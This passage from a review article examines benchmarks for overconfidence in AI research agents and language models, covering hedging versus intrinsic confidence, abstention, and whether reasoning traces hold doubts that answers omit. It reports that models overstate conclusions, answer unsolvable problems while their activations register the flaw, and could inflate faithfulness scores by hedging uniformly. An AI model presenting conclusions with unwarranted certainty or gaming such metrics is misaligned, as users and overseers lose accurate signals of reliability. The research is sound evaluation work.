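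| Scored by | GPT-5.6 Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

The published results use GPT-5 as the judge. It comes from the same company as Luna, which might have biased it in Luna's favor. But the judges from Google and Anthropic also ranked Luna first, and their scores put an even wider gap between Luna and Gemini than GPT-5's did. The gap was much wider in all three models' scores than in the annotator's, where the two systems' means differed by only 0.75.

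The order of these three systems is thus fairly secure, but the exact percentages depend on the judge. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, every system would have looked far worse. It is reasonable to conclude that a sizeable share of the agents' main conclusions go beyond their sources, and that Gemini Deep Research did this much more than Luna. The "at least 22%" figure is based on what one judge flagged, and a stricter or more lenient reader could easily get a different number.

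The rubric may add to the disagreement. It tells the judge to find the smallest repair, but later says that the repairs "are not the test" and that the score should depend on how the evidence for the claim compares with the evidence against it. If a claim is slightly too broad and the only evidence against it is weak, the first instruction might lead to a 3 and the second to a 2.

The 73 claims test only the last step, in which the judge scores evidence the agents have already collected. To test whether that evidence was useful, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their reports using it. The revised reports improved on an independent set of expert criteria at least as much as when the models had the full documents. The agents had evidently found useful material, but this doesn't show that they represented both sides of each claim fairly.

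### DeepTRACE's narrower test of overconfidence

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine search and research products. Of these, 168 were on debated subjects, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. For each answer to a debate question, a model judge labeled the statements as for, against or neutral and rated how confident the whole answer sounded, from 1 to 5. On 100 answers, its confidence ratings had a correlation of 0.72 with those of human annotators.

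An answer is one-sided if it lacks either statements for or statements against. It is overconfident only if it is one-sided and has the maximum confidence score of 5. The researchers require both because it is hard to say how confident an answer to a given question should be.

Requiring both conditions greatly reduces the number of answers that count as overconfident. The deep-research modes gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of the debate questions, but only 0–20% of their answers counted as overconfident. Microsoft's Copilot Think Deeper had the widest gap, with 95% of its answers one-sided and none overconfident. A one-sided answer with a confidence of 4 does not count as overconfident, however little its sources support it.

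The researchers conclude that deep research makes these products less overconfident. That is true compared with Perplexity's ordinary search, which was one-sided on over 83% of debate questions and almost always sounded very confident. But GPT-5's overconfidence barely changed, from 16% of answers with ordinary web search to 15% in deep-research mode. Its share of one-sided answers fell more, from 70% to 55%.

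The measure of one-sidedness also has problems. Many of the debate questions are requests for one side of the argument. When the researchers asked GPT-5's deep-research mode why bottled water should be banned, it argued mostly for a ban, and when they asked why it should not be banned, it argued against one. Such answers could mislead someone who doesn't notice how they phrased the question, but they are also what the person requested. The measure also counts an answer as balanced if it contains a single opposing statement. GPT-5's deep-research answers averaged 142 statements, so an answer of that length could have 141 on one side and still count as balanced.

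The overconfidence test uses only the question and the answer, not the cited sources. An answer that confidently reported agreement among the cited studies would therefore count as overconfident even if they all agreed.

### ConflictScore and sources that disagree

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) compares the claims in a response with a set of documents and looks for claims on which the documents disagree. A model breaks the response into small factual claims and, for each claim, labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. A claim has a conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. An ordinary fact-checker that stops at the first supporting document would miss the conflict.

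The method gives two scores. The first is the share of claims that have a conflict. The second averages this ratio over all the claims:

contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

Lower is better for both measures. In one of their examples, a chatbot says that vaccination is strongly recommended for everyone. Two of the documents it retrieved support this and two contradict it, so the claim counts as having a conflict, and its ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. A better answer recommends vaccination in general but mentions exceptions, such as severe allergies. The method counts partial support as support, so all four documents count as supporting this version, and the ratio falls to zero.

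The labelling itself works well. A Gemini model correctly identified whether a claim had a conflict in 93% of 2,293 test items. In a sample of 50 of its errors, more than half were mistakes in the test data.

The scores are harder to interpret when a model writes a whole report. Liu and colleagues had three fairly small models write three-paragraph reports on 100 topics where the sources disagreed. Half or slightly more of the claims had a conflict. Asking the models to hedge and acknowledge disagreement changed that share by less than two percentage points, and for one model the most detailed instructions increased it.

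The researchers suggest that this result may come from how reports are split into claims, not from models ignoring the instructions. A careful report might say that one study found a benefit and another found none. Splitting that statement produces one claim that there is a benefit and another that there isn't, and each conflicts with some of the documents. The report would score badly even though a reader would find it balanced. It would score well if both findings were kept in one claim.

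Singha Roy and colleagues point out the opposite problem, that a claim can be too broad even when every document supports it. Three trials in small clinics might all support "reminders reduce missed appointments", and ConflictScore would not flag the claim, because no document reports that reminders fail in large hospitals.

### Why the measures disagree

Three invented reports answer the question of why cities should make their buses free. Reports A and C cite the same four studies. Two of these found that free buses attracted more passengers, and two found no change. Report B cites three studies of small towns, all of which found an increase in passengers. The scores are what each method would probably give.

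| Report | What it concludes | SmoothScore | DeepTRACE | ConflictScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two studies found more passengers and two found no change, so the question is open | 1 | Balanced | Poor, if split into separate claims |
| B | Free buses clearly attract more passengers in any city | 3 or more | One-sided and overconfident | Perfect |
| C | Free buses would probably attract more passengers | 3 or 4 | One-sided but not overconfident | Poor |

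Report A is the best of the three, but it can do worse than report B on ConflictScore. Report B's conclusion is too broad, which ConflictScore misses because nobody has studied large cities, so no document contradicts it. DeepTRACE flags report B, but only for its tone and lack of balance. If report B had added a sentence about the cost of free buses, it would have counted as balanced while claiming just as much about passengers. Report C leaves out half its evidence, but it says "probably", which is enough to avoid DeepTRACE's overconfidence label.

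The methods also score different amounts of text. SmoothScore covers only a report's main conclusions, ConflictScore covers every factual claim, and DeepTRACE's overconfidence test covers the whole answer. A report with thirty accurate background facts and one badly overstated conclusion would score well on ConflictScore and poorly on SmoothScore.

DeepTRACE and SmoothScore got very different results for Gemini Deep Research. In August 2025, DeepTRACE classed 11% of its answers to debate questions as overconfident. SmoothScore's judge gave 85–93% of the main conclusions from a 2026 version a score of 3 or more. Some of the gap may be a real change, since the versions and questions were different, but both figures could be right even for the same set of reports. DeepTRACE would not class a one-sided answer that sounds only fairly confident as overconfident, but SmoothScore's judge would still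 give it 3 or more.

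## Comparing the wording with the model's own confidence

Researchers estimate the model's intrinsic confidence in a conclusion separately and then compare it with the wording, because checking the conclusion against its sources doesn't measure that confidence.

### Estimating confidence by repetition

Yona and colleagues set out the usual method in 2024. After a model answers a question, they draw 20 more answers to the same question, and a model judge counts how many of them contradict the first:

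intrinsic confidence = 1 − (contradicting answers / repeated answers)

Hedges don't affect the count, so "I think he was born in 1961" agrees with a first answer of 1961, and "probably 1955" contradicts it. Eight contradictions in 20 answers would give a confidence of 0.6. The counting seems reliable, since on 100 examples the judge's confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' own labels.

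Longer answers are harder to compare because a repeated answer may not mention the claim being checked. Yona and colleagues count only contradictions, so an omission doesn't lower the confidence score. In *MetaFaith*, the judge looks for support, so an omission can lower it. If a minor detail appears in one of 20 repeated answers and none of the others contradicts it, it could score 1 by the first rule and close to 0 by the second. Reports contain many such details, so anyone who applies the method to them has to choose a rule and state it.

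### The faithfulness score

Yona and colleagues then compare each assertion's decisiveness with the model's confidence in it:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose a model writes, "The senator took office in 1994. She had probably been a lawyer." The first assertion has a decisiveness of 1.0 and the second 0.7. Repeated answers give a confidence of 0.6 in the date and 0.8 in the profession. The gaps are 0.4 and 0.1, so the score is

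1 − (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.75

The model overstated its confidence in the date and slightly understated its confidence in the profession. The formula counts both as the same kind of error because it ignores whether a gap is positive or negative. Anyone studying overstatement should keep the sign of each gap and look at the largest gaps separately, as with any mean gap.

### Averaging over many answers

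Average faithfulness over many questions is hard to interpret. If a model never hedges, its faithfulness on each answer equals its confidence in that answer. The model would score 0.9 on questions where its confidence averages 0.9 and 0.5 on questions where it averages 0.5, even though it hedged on neither set.

Yona and colleagues correct for this with a measure called conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. They sort the answers into ten bands by intrinsic confidence, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. They average faithfulness within each band, then average the ten results with equal weight. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest band, 0.15 in the next and so on up to 0.95, so its cMFG is about 0.5.

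Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose wording has nothing to do with its confidence. This is right for a model that always sounds certain, but other fixed habits score much higher:

| How the model words every answer | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| As a plain fact | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| With "probably" | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| As an even chance | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| To match its confidence exactly | Varies | 1.00 |

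A model could therefore raise its score from 0.5 to 0.71 by putting "probably" in front of every answer, without helping readers tell its firm answers from its guesses. A score in this range means little unless the researchers also show that the model sounds more certain when it is more confident.

Another problem is that the ten bands count equally, even when one has three answers and another has 900, so a few odd answers can move the result. Gani and colleagues, who study reasoning traces, use a version with equal numbers of answers in each band.

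### Measurements from 2024 to 2026

In their original study, Yona and colleagues asked three Gemini models and two GPT models short factual questions from two datasets. With an ordinary prompt, the models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 and never hedged, although their answers often changed when the question was repeated. Asking the models to hedge when unsure raised the best scores to 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4. However, the models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and failed to hedge others that they kept changing.

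*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, including mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning. Without a request to express uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of five prompts for each dataset, they ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. These higher scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the prompts after seeing the scores. The exact wording of the request made little difference. Larger models did only a little better than smaller ones from the same family, and harder datasets did not consistently produce lower scores.

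Most of that improvement could have come from hedging more everywhere. Decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence for most models, for example 0.19 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and −0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B. These correlations compare averages for whole datasets, so they can't show how well a model hedges individual answers, but they give little evidence that the wording followed the model's confidence.

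The two studies used different judges, so their scores are not directly comparable. On 300 short answers, the *MetaFaith* judge's decisiveness scores correlated with human ratings of the hedges at 0.67, compared with 0.21 for the scoring method from 2024.

Making a model's confidence more accurate does not necessarily make its wording more faithful to that confidence. *MetaFaith* tested a published prompt that improves the accuracy of stated confidence by having the model list facts and reflect on them first. The prompt lowered four models' faithfulness (cMFG) scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29. The paper's own prompts, which were designed for faithfulness, raised the scores.

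In May 2026, Yona and colleagues summarized the method and gave 0.5–0.7 as the typical range of scores for leading models. They did not present this range as a new experimental result. A model could score at least 0.7 by saying "probably" every time.

These scores are based on the assumption that "probably" means the same in a model's writing as it does to a human reader. But a model might use hedges consistently in its own way. If its confidence was always 80% when it wrote "perhaps", for example, a reader who learned this could infer its confidence from the word. Liu and Cohan tested for this in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each hedge, they calculated the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contained it.

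The models' average confidence differed little from one hedge to another. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages was typically 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the models' confidence in single answers ranged from 0 to 1. The averages also shifted between subjects. When the researchers used GPT-5's averages from one dataset to predict its confidence in another, the typical error was 0.26, compared with 0.11 within the same dataset.

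Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order across datasets, but this was largely because the researchers counted the absence of a hedge as one of the options. When they excluded that option, the average rank correlation for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.39. A hedge from one of these models may therefore mean it is less sure, but a reader shouldn't infer much from its choice of "possibly" over "probably".

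### Whether wording separates right answers from wrong ones

Wording that matches the model's confidence helps readers judge whether a claim is true only if that confidence is a good guide to accuracy. Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) report in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that the models' stated confidence was higher than their accuracy on average. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and were underconfident on the easiest ones. Research reports tend to involve hard questions, so the confidence stated in them may be especially inflated.

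Most reports give no confidence figures, so readers must rely on hedges. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested how useful hedges are when models haven't been asked for them. They asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

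75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, compared with 88.9% of the right answers. The models hedged more often when they were wrong, but the difference was too small to be much help in telling wrong answers from right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, and unhedged answers were wrong 40% of the time.

Sadi and colleagues summarize this with a measure called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Imagine picking one wrong answer and one right answer at random, then using only their wording to guess which is wrong. If just one has a hedge, choose that one, and otherwise toss a coin. The AUROC is the chance of guessing correctly, so 0.5 means that the wording is useless and 1 means that it is a perfect guide. In this study, only the wrong answer had a hedge in about 22% of such pairs, and only the right answer had one in about 8%. The other 70% come down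 to a coin toss:

0.22 + 0.70 / 2 = 0.57

The researchers' own figure, from a scale with three levels of certainty, was 0.56.

The models could probably do better than this. Yona and colleagues' 2026 review found that measures of intrinsic confidence usually separate right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. The tests used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models have information about their likely errors that their wording doesn't convey.

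Even that information is limited. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5% by refusing to answer when unsure, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. They therefore prefer hedging, which still gives the reader an answer.

The title *Wrong with Confidence* slightly overstates the results. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers contained emphatic words such as "definitely", and most of the rest were plain statements. Plain statements sound certain to most readers, but the researchers had told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. They planned to repeat the questions to measure consistency but did not do so. The study therefore can't show whether the models had low confidence in their unhedged wrong answers or would have given the same answers every time.

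The questions with missing details matter for reports because people often give research agents vague instructions. The models asked for clarification or declined to answer for about a third of these questions. When they did answer, only 5.7% of their answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail. Similarly, an agent asked whether "the new rules" are working could pick one country's rules and report a firm conclusion without saying that it had made that choice.

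### What stated confidence predicts

Asking a model for a number avoids the vagueness of hedges, but the number may not measure how likely the model's answer is to be correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, ran a two-stage test. In the first stage, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. In the second, it saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, which meant a fictitious user would see it, or to say "I don't know". The model did not know about the second stage when it gave its rating.

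Kumaran then calculated two AUROCs for the stated confidence ratings, one for predicting whether the model would commit and one for predicting whether the answer was right. Across eight models and four sets of questions, the AUROC for commitment was higher by 0.16 on average. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers as they produced them showed no such difference. In the four models that did not reason before answering, these probabilities were better than the ratings at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.62–0.80 compared with 0.51–0.68.

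This gap could arise even if stated confidence were purely an estimate of truth. If a model committed whenever its confidence was above 60%, its confidence would predict every decision perfectly, because it determines the decision, but would predict the truth only as well as the model's knowledge allowed.

Kumaran addressed this by removing the part of each rating that the answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted whether the model would commit to an answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64 when the ratings were in words, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. So stated confidence seems to include something that affects whether the model commits to an answer but is unrelated to whether the answer is right. Kumaran also found that Gemma 4's internal state just after answering predicted its later decision much better than it predicted correctness, with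 AUROCs of about 0.94 and 0.66.

The argument assumes that the answer probabilities are a good measure of the model's evidence. That is less plausible for reasoning models, which spread their uncertainty over a long reasoning trace. In four of seven comparisons on such models, stated confidence was better than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence also carries some information for the other models, since every model was more likely to output "I don't know" after a wrong answer than after a right one. But a figure such as "90% certain" in a report may be better evidence that the model would give the same conclusion again than that the conclusion is true.

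The timing of the confidence question also matters. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied small research agents that search Wikipedia and give short answers. They asked each agent to rate its confidence after its last search and again after it had written its answer. The agent had the same evidence both times, but the earlier rating was closer to its accuracy in all four versions they tested.

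Neither confidence rating matched accuracy well without special training. One agent trained only to give correct answers was right 37% of the time, and its final ratings differed from its accuracy by an average of 52 percentage points. Nobody appears to have tested whether the pattern holds for long reports, but if it does, it would be better to ask a model how sure it is before it drafts the conclusion.

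### Confidence in long texts

Almost all of this evidence comes from short answers, and models may hedge differently when they write at length. *UNCLE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same facts in both formats. The researchers asked ten models to write a paragraph covering a list of details about a person, company, film, astronomical object or disease, and also asked about each detail separately. In both prompts, they told the model to express uncertainty about anything it was unsure of.

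The models flagged as uncertain very few of the facts they didn't know. In long answers, GPT-4 flagged the most, at 6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged about 1%. In short answers, no model flagged more than 5.4%. When the models did express uncertainty in a long answer, it was often about something they knew. For nine of the ten models, fewer than half of the facts they hedged were ones they didn't know.

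That last result is probably too harsh. Yang and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model got it right in at least one of five attempts. A model that was right only once in five has good reason to hedge, but the benchmark counts the hedge as a mistake. The low flagging rates don't have this problem, because they cover only facts that the model got wrong all five times. But all ten models are old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

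Yang and colleagues also trained two models to express uncertainty, but the models still often hedged a fact in one format and stated it flatly in the other. So a model that hedges well in short answers may not do so in a report.

A long text can mix well-supported claims with guesses, so several recent projects score each claim separately. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) train models to attach a confidence to each claim as they plan a long answer. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that splits an answer into claims and scores each one by its consistency across repeated answers and by the model's own check of it, without access to the model's internal workings. The scores were better calibrated on ordinary factual questions but unreliable on questions with a false premise. This weakness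 is worrying for reports because people often ask why something happened when it didn't.

*Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) comes closest to applying this to reports. They point out that nobody can directly calibrate the claims in an open-ended report, because there is no answer key. Their agent breaks a topic into smaller questions and gives a confidence score as it researches each one. They describe the score as assessing how well the evidence so far supports the current answer. This would make it closer to warranted strength than to the usual kind of confidence, but they tested its calibration against whether answers to benchmark questions were right. Its error was 0.34 on a normalized scale, slightly lower than Claude Sonnet 4's 0.36.

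The scores also apply to the research, not to the conclusion, which a separate step writes later from the notes. Good scores for the individual findings would therefore not prevent an overstated conclusion.

Even a perfect measure of the model's confidence would not replace the other comparisons. GPT-5.6 Luna's claim that token-based image models are "more promising" went well beyond its sources. If Luna had reached the same view in all 20 repeated reports, its confidence would have been 1.0, and the formula would have marked the claim down only for being too cautious. A conclusion can also fit its sources and still be unfaithful. For example, a model that is certain of a fact from its training might write "probably" because the only document it found was weak. The formula would count that sensible hedge as an error.

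A checker could still use repetition by removing the report's conclusion, giving the model the finished body 20 times and having it write a new conclusion each time. Rerunning the whole agent is more expensive, and the results are harder to interpret because each run may find different documents. Suppose the body of the report on streetlamps led to "the new lamps cut the bill" in 11 runs and to "cheaper electricity explains the fall" in nine. The model's confidence in the first conclusion would be 0.55, and the word "clearly" would be hard to defend. Agreement across all 20 runs would be weaker evidence for the conclusion than a split is against it, because the model could make the same unjustified leap every time.

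## Comparing the final answer with the reasoning before it

A checker can also search the model's reasoning trace for doubts that the answer leaves out. Unanswerable questions are a good place to start. If a question omits a fact that the answer depends on, reasoning can't supply it, so any definite answer claims too much.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gathers over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, which also contain answerable ones for comparison. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about things nobody knows, some have a false premise and some omit a necessary detail. For example, nobody can say how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. The researchers also made their own unanswerable questions by deleting the background from maths and science problems, leaving only the final question.

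A model abstains if it declines to give a definite answer, which includes saying "I don't know", adding a caveat or pointing out what is missing. A small model classified the responses and was 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

### Abstention after reasoning training

To find out what reasoning training does, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. DeepSeek R1 Distill comes from Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 comes from Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average on unanswerable questions, and they abstained less even in maths and science, where they are strongest. They often made up the missing information.

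The benchmark covered 20 models, but the 24% figure comes from only these two pairs. The models also had to answer after 4,000 tokens of reasoning, so some may not have finished, but a higher limit probably wouldn't have improved abstention. As the researchers raised s1.1's limit from 512 tokens to 4,096, its accuracy improved, but its abstention stayed flat on one maths dataset and got worse on another.

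Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved over the first two stages, in which the model imitates good answers and then learns from people's preferences. It fell after the last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify, such as the result of a sum. On questions with missing details, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage.

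The most relevant result for overstatement is that, when the judge saw the traces as well as the answers, it found more uncertainty in the traces, even though the models still gave definite answers. But the judge also found more "abstentions" on questions that do have answers, especially for s1.1, whose developers had encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work. So some of the extra uncertainty in the traces was just a habit of style.

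### Newer models

In September 2026, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues ran a similar comparison on six pairs of newer open models in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. Every reasoning model was better at answering answerable questions than at abstaining on underspecified ones, while four of the six ordinary versions were better at abstaining. Part of that difference could arise because reasoning training makes models better at answering. The reasoning traces are more telling, because the models typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of the trace and then carried on reasoning.

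The effect also appears in at least one larger model from 2026. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models decline robot instructions they should not carry out. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 abstained less often when its reasoning effort was set higher.

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, always with an option to abstain. They then replaced the correct answer with a wrong one and asked again. ChatGPT Astra's abstention rate rose from 63% to 74%, and Claude Fable 5.1's rose by a similar amount. The other six models' rates rose by an average of only about three percentage points, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

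When the correct answer was available, the models' abstention rates ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for Astra, so a high rate may only reflect a general tendency to abstain. The models also didn't have the research papers, and a model can't detect that the right option is missing if it hasn't learned the finding. All eight models reasoned at high effort, so the study can't show whether reasoning made them better or worse at detecting this.

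### Models that find the flaw and answer anyway

The studies of GPT 5.4 and the Arctic questions measured answers but not reasoning traces. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared answers with traces in five open models, using 1,000 maths problems that have no solution. One problem asks for the value of (1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 − 1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3) but doesn't define the operation ⊗.

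The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. On one test set, they did so for 17% to 54% of the unsolvable problems. For the rest, they either made up the missing information and gave an answer, or repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens.

The researchers then interrupted the failed traces at various points and asked for an immediate answer. The model could correctly reply "I don't know" in more than half of the traces that had gone in circles and in a notable share of those that had ended in an invented answer. A model might say "I don't know" by luck, so the researchers also asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and its explanation was often right.

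That request reveals that something is wrong with the problem. A correct explanation therefore shows only that the model can find the flaw when told there is one, not that it had already found it. A test of the models' internal states avoids giving this hint. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using only the model's activations, and by the end of the trace it was right more than 80% of the time for most models. The activations contained the information, but the classifier can't show whether the model used it. "Err knowingly" is therefore a little strong, though the results do suggest that the models often answered when they had enough information to abstain.

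### Whether "perhaps" and "wait" express doubt

A trace full of hedges is poor evidence of hidden doubt if the hedges don't reflect how likely the model is to change its answer. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues looked for phrases in traces that predict confidence (*Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, 2026). They gave nine models 21,500 multiple-choice questions, added "So, the answer is" to the end of each trace and recorded the probability of the option the model chose. They then used a regression to assign each phrase a weight, which is positive if the phrase goes with higher confidence.

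The table shows some of the weights for two models DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama on R1's reasoning. The phrases leave out small words, so "answer wait let" could come from "that's the answer. Wait, let me".

| Phrase | R1 Qwen | R1 Llama |
|---|---|---|
| perhaps | −3.89 | −3.28 |
| answer alternatively perhaps | +1.25 | +1.03 |
| answer wait let | +1.54 | +1.31 |

In the weights that Ozaki and colleagues report, "perhaps" alone goes with lower confidence, and only some longer phrases containing it go with higher confidence. Their discussion nevertheless lists "perhaps" among the expressions that raise confidence. "Wait" does go with higher confidence in R1 Llama, possibly because models often write "wait, let me double-check" after settling on an answer. Many phrases had positive weights in one model and negative weights in another, so a list of words expressing doubt that works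 for one model may not work for another.

Telling the models to avoid the five phrases with the highest weights improved calibration in seven of the nine models, so the researchers argue that the phrases cause overconfidence. But telling the models to use those phrases also improved calibration in five of those seven. Since opposite instructions had the same effect, the phrases probably aren't the cause. Telling R1 Llama to avoid them also cut its accuracy from 62% to 25%.

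### When the answer becomes fixed

A hedge's position in the trace may matter more than its wording. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately and recorded its confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, and stayed high afterwards. Google's Gemma 4 often reached this boundary after only 13–23% of the trace, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

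Before the boundary, the models sometimes favored one answer with high confidence and then switched to another, so doubts expressed there can be real. After it, gpt-oss-20b still hedged and rechecked often, but the probability of its final answer barely changed.

The researchers also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition maths problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the rest of the trace, the model kept its answer 61% of the time. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary, it kept its answer 95% of the time. But when they altered half of the later numbers, it kept its answer 72% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that this part of the trace has little or no influence.

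Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, used a similar method on Qwen3-4B and found that the answer changed during reasoning on only 32% of questions. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. Reasoning looks less useful in these results than in Scalena and colleagues', mainly because the two groups chose different questions. Scalena and colleagues dropped questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, while Datta and colleagues kept them. Datta and colleagues' average also includes tasks such as choosing a tool, where the answer almost never changed.

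Both studies used tasks with short answers. A research report may make dozens of claims, and the model could settle on each at a different point, so there may be no single boundary for the whole report.

### Hesitant wording and measured confidence

Gani and colleagues compared the wording of traces with the model's confidence more directly. They tested seven models on five datasets covering maths, science, law, expert knowledge and multi-step stories. For each trace, they scored how decisive individual steps were and applied the usual faithfulness formula to them. They did not score the final answers, so the study can't show how much of the doubt in a trace is missing from the answer.

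They estimated the model's confidence in three ways. One uses the model's hidden states and carries uncertainty about earlier steps forward to later ones. Another uses the probabilities of possible next tokens. For the third, they returned the model to the start of a step, had it continue ten times and counted how many continuations were consistent with what it originally wrote. The table gives the average faithfulness of two of the models under each method. It also gives the rank correlation between a step's decisiveness and the model's confidence in it, averaged over models, datasets and prompts.

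| Confidence estimated from | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B | Correlation with wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Token probabilities | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Repeated continuations | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.16 |

The choice of method affects which model looks more faithful. DeepSeek-R1-8B looks more faithful by the first two methods, and QwQ-32B does, narrowly, by the third. For whole traces, the correlation between the model's confidence and its wording is 0.63 when confidence is measured with token probabilities and only 0.10 when it is measured with repeated continuations. A researcher could conclude from the first figure that hedges in traces follow the model's confidence fairly well, or from the second that they barely follow it at all. Token probabilities may correlate best with the wording because they partly depend on it.

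The team also compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on DeepSeek-R1's maths and science traces. On hard science questions, this training lowered the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B's wording from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence, measured from its hidden states, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. The Qwen model changed similarly. The training seems to have made the models' wording more hesitant without lowering their confidence. Prompts that had made ordinary models' wording more faithful had almost no effect on reasoning models.

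### Resolved doubt and hidden doubt

A definite answer may be appropriate even after hesitant reasoning, because the purpose of reasoning is to settle doubts. A report that repeated every doubt the model had considered would be misleading and tedious. The finding that later checks rarely change the answer is consistent with this view, since confirming an answer also counts as checking it.

This defense doesn't work for questions with missing information, where the doubt can't be settled. Most research questions are somewhere in between, so the checker has to find out what happened to each doubt. Suppose a model is working on the report about text-message reminders, and in its trace it considers whether longer opening hours caused the fall in missed appointments. If it then finds that the longer hours began after the fall, the doubt is resolved and the report can leave it out. But if it decides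 to focus on reminders because the user asked about them, the doubt remains, and leaving it out of the report hides it.

A hedge count would treat these two traces alike. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, try to do better by also counting signs of checking, such as "let me verify":

hedge-to-verify ratio = hedges / (checks + 1)

A high score is supposed to mean that the model left doubts open. A trace with six hedges scores 3 if it contains one check and 1 if it contains five. The ratio separated right from wrong answers fairly well across seven models and three sets of multiple-choice questions, with an average AUROC of 0.75. But it doesn't depend on what the model checked, so a trace could express doubt about the cause of the fall, verify the arithmetic five times and still get a low score.

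Traces without hedges led to the right answer 96% of the time. Pandey and colleagues' figures imply that traces with hedges did so about 75% of the time. Hedges therefore give some information about errors, whatever their effect on the model. But the lower figure doesn't prove that the doubts were unresolved, since harder questions probably produce both more hedges and more mistakes.

Better evidence would come from comparing reasoning traces from equally hard questions. If models really resolve their doubts, answers should be right about as often when the trace contains an apparently resolved doubt as when it contains no doubt. Researchers could also delete the sentence that seems to settle the doubt, stop the model from reasoning further and ask for the conclusion again. If the conclusion becomes weaker, the model was probably relying on that sentence. If it stays as firm, the model may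 not have really resolved the doubt, although it could also have had other grounds for its conclusion.

### Having a second model read the trace

A checker can give another model the reasoning trace without the final answer and ask it to estimate how likely each possible answer is. If the other model rates reminders and opening hours as equally likely, but the report says that reminders "clearly" worked, the report has probably left out doubt that was visible in the trace.

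Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, compared the confidence that a version of DeepSeek R1 stated in its answers to 270 questions with scores from GPT-4o mini, which saw only the reasoning trace. When R1 had reasoned for about 3,400 tokens, its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85, and GPT-4o mini's scores reached 0.84. The two sets of scores were about equally useful but often disagreed about particular questions, with a rank correlation of only 0.57. The method is therefore better for averages over many reports than for a verdict on one.

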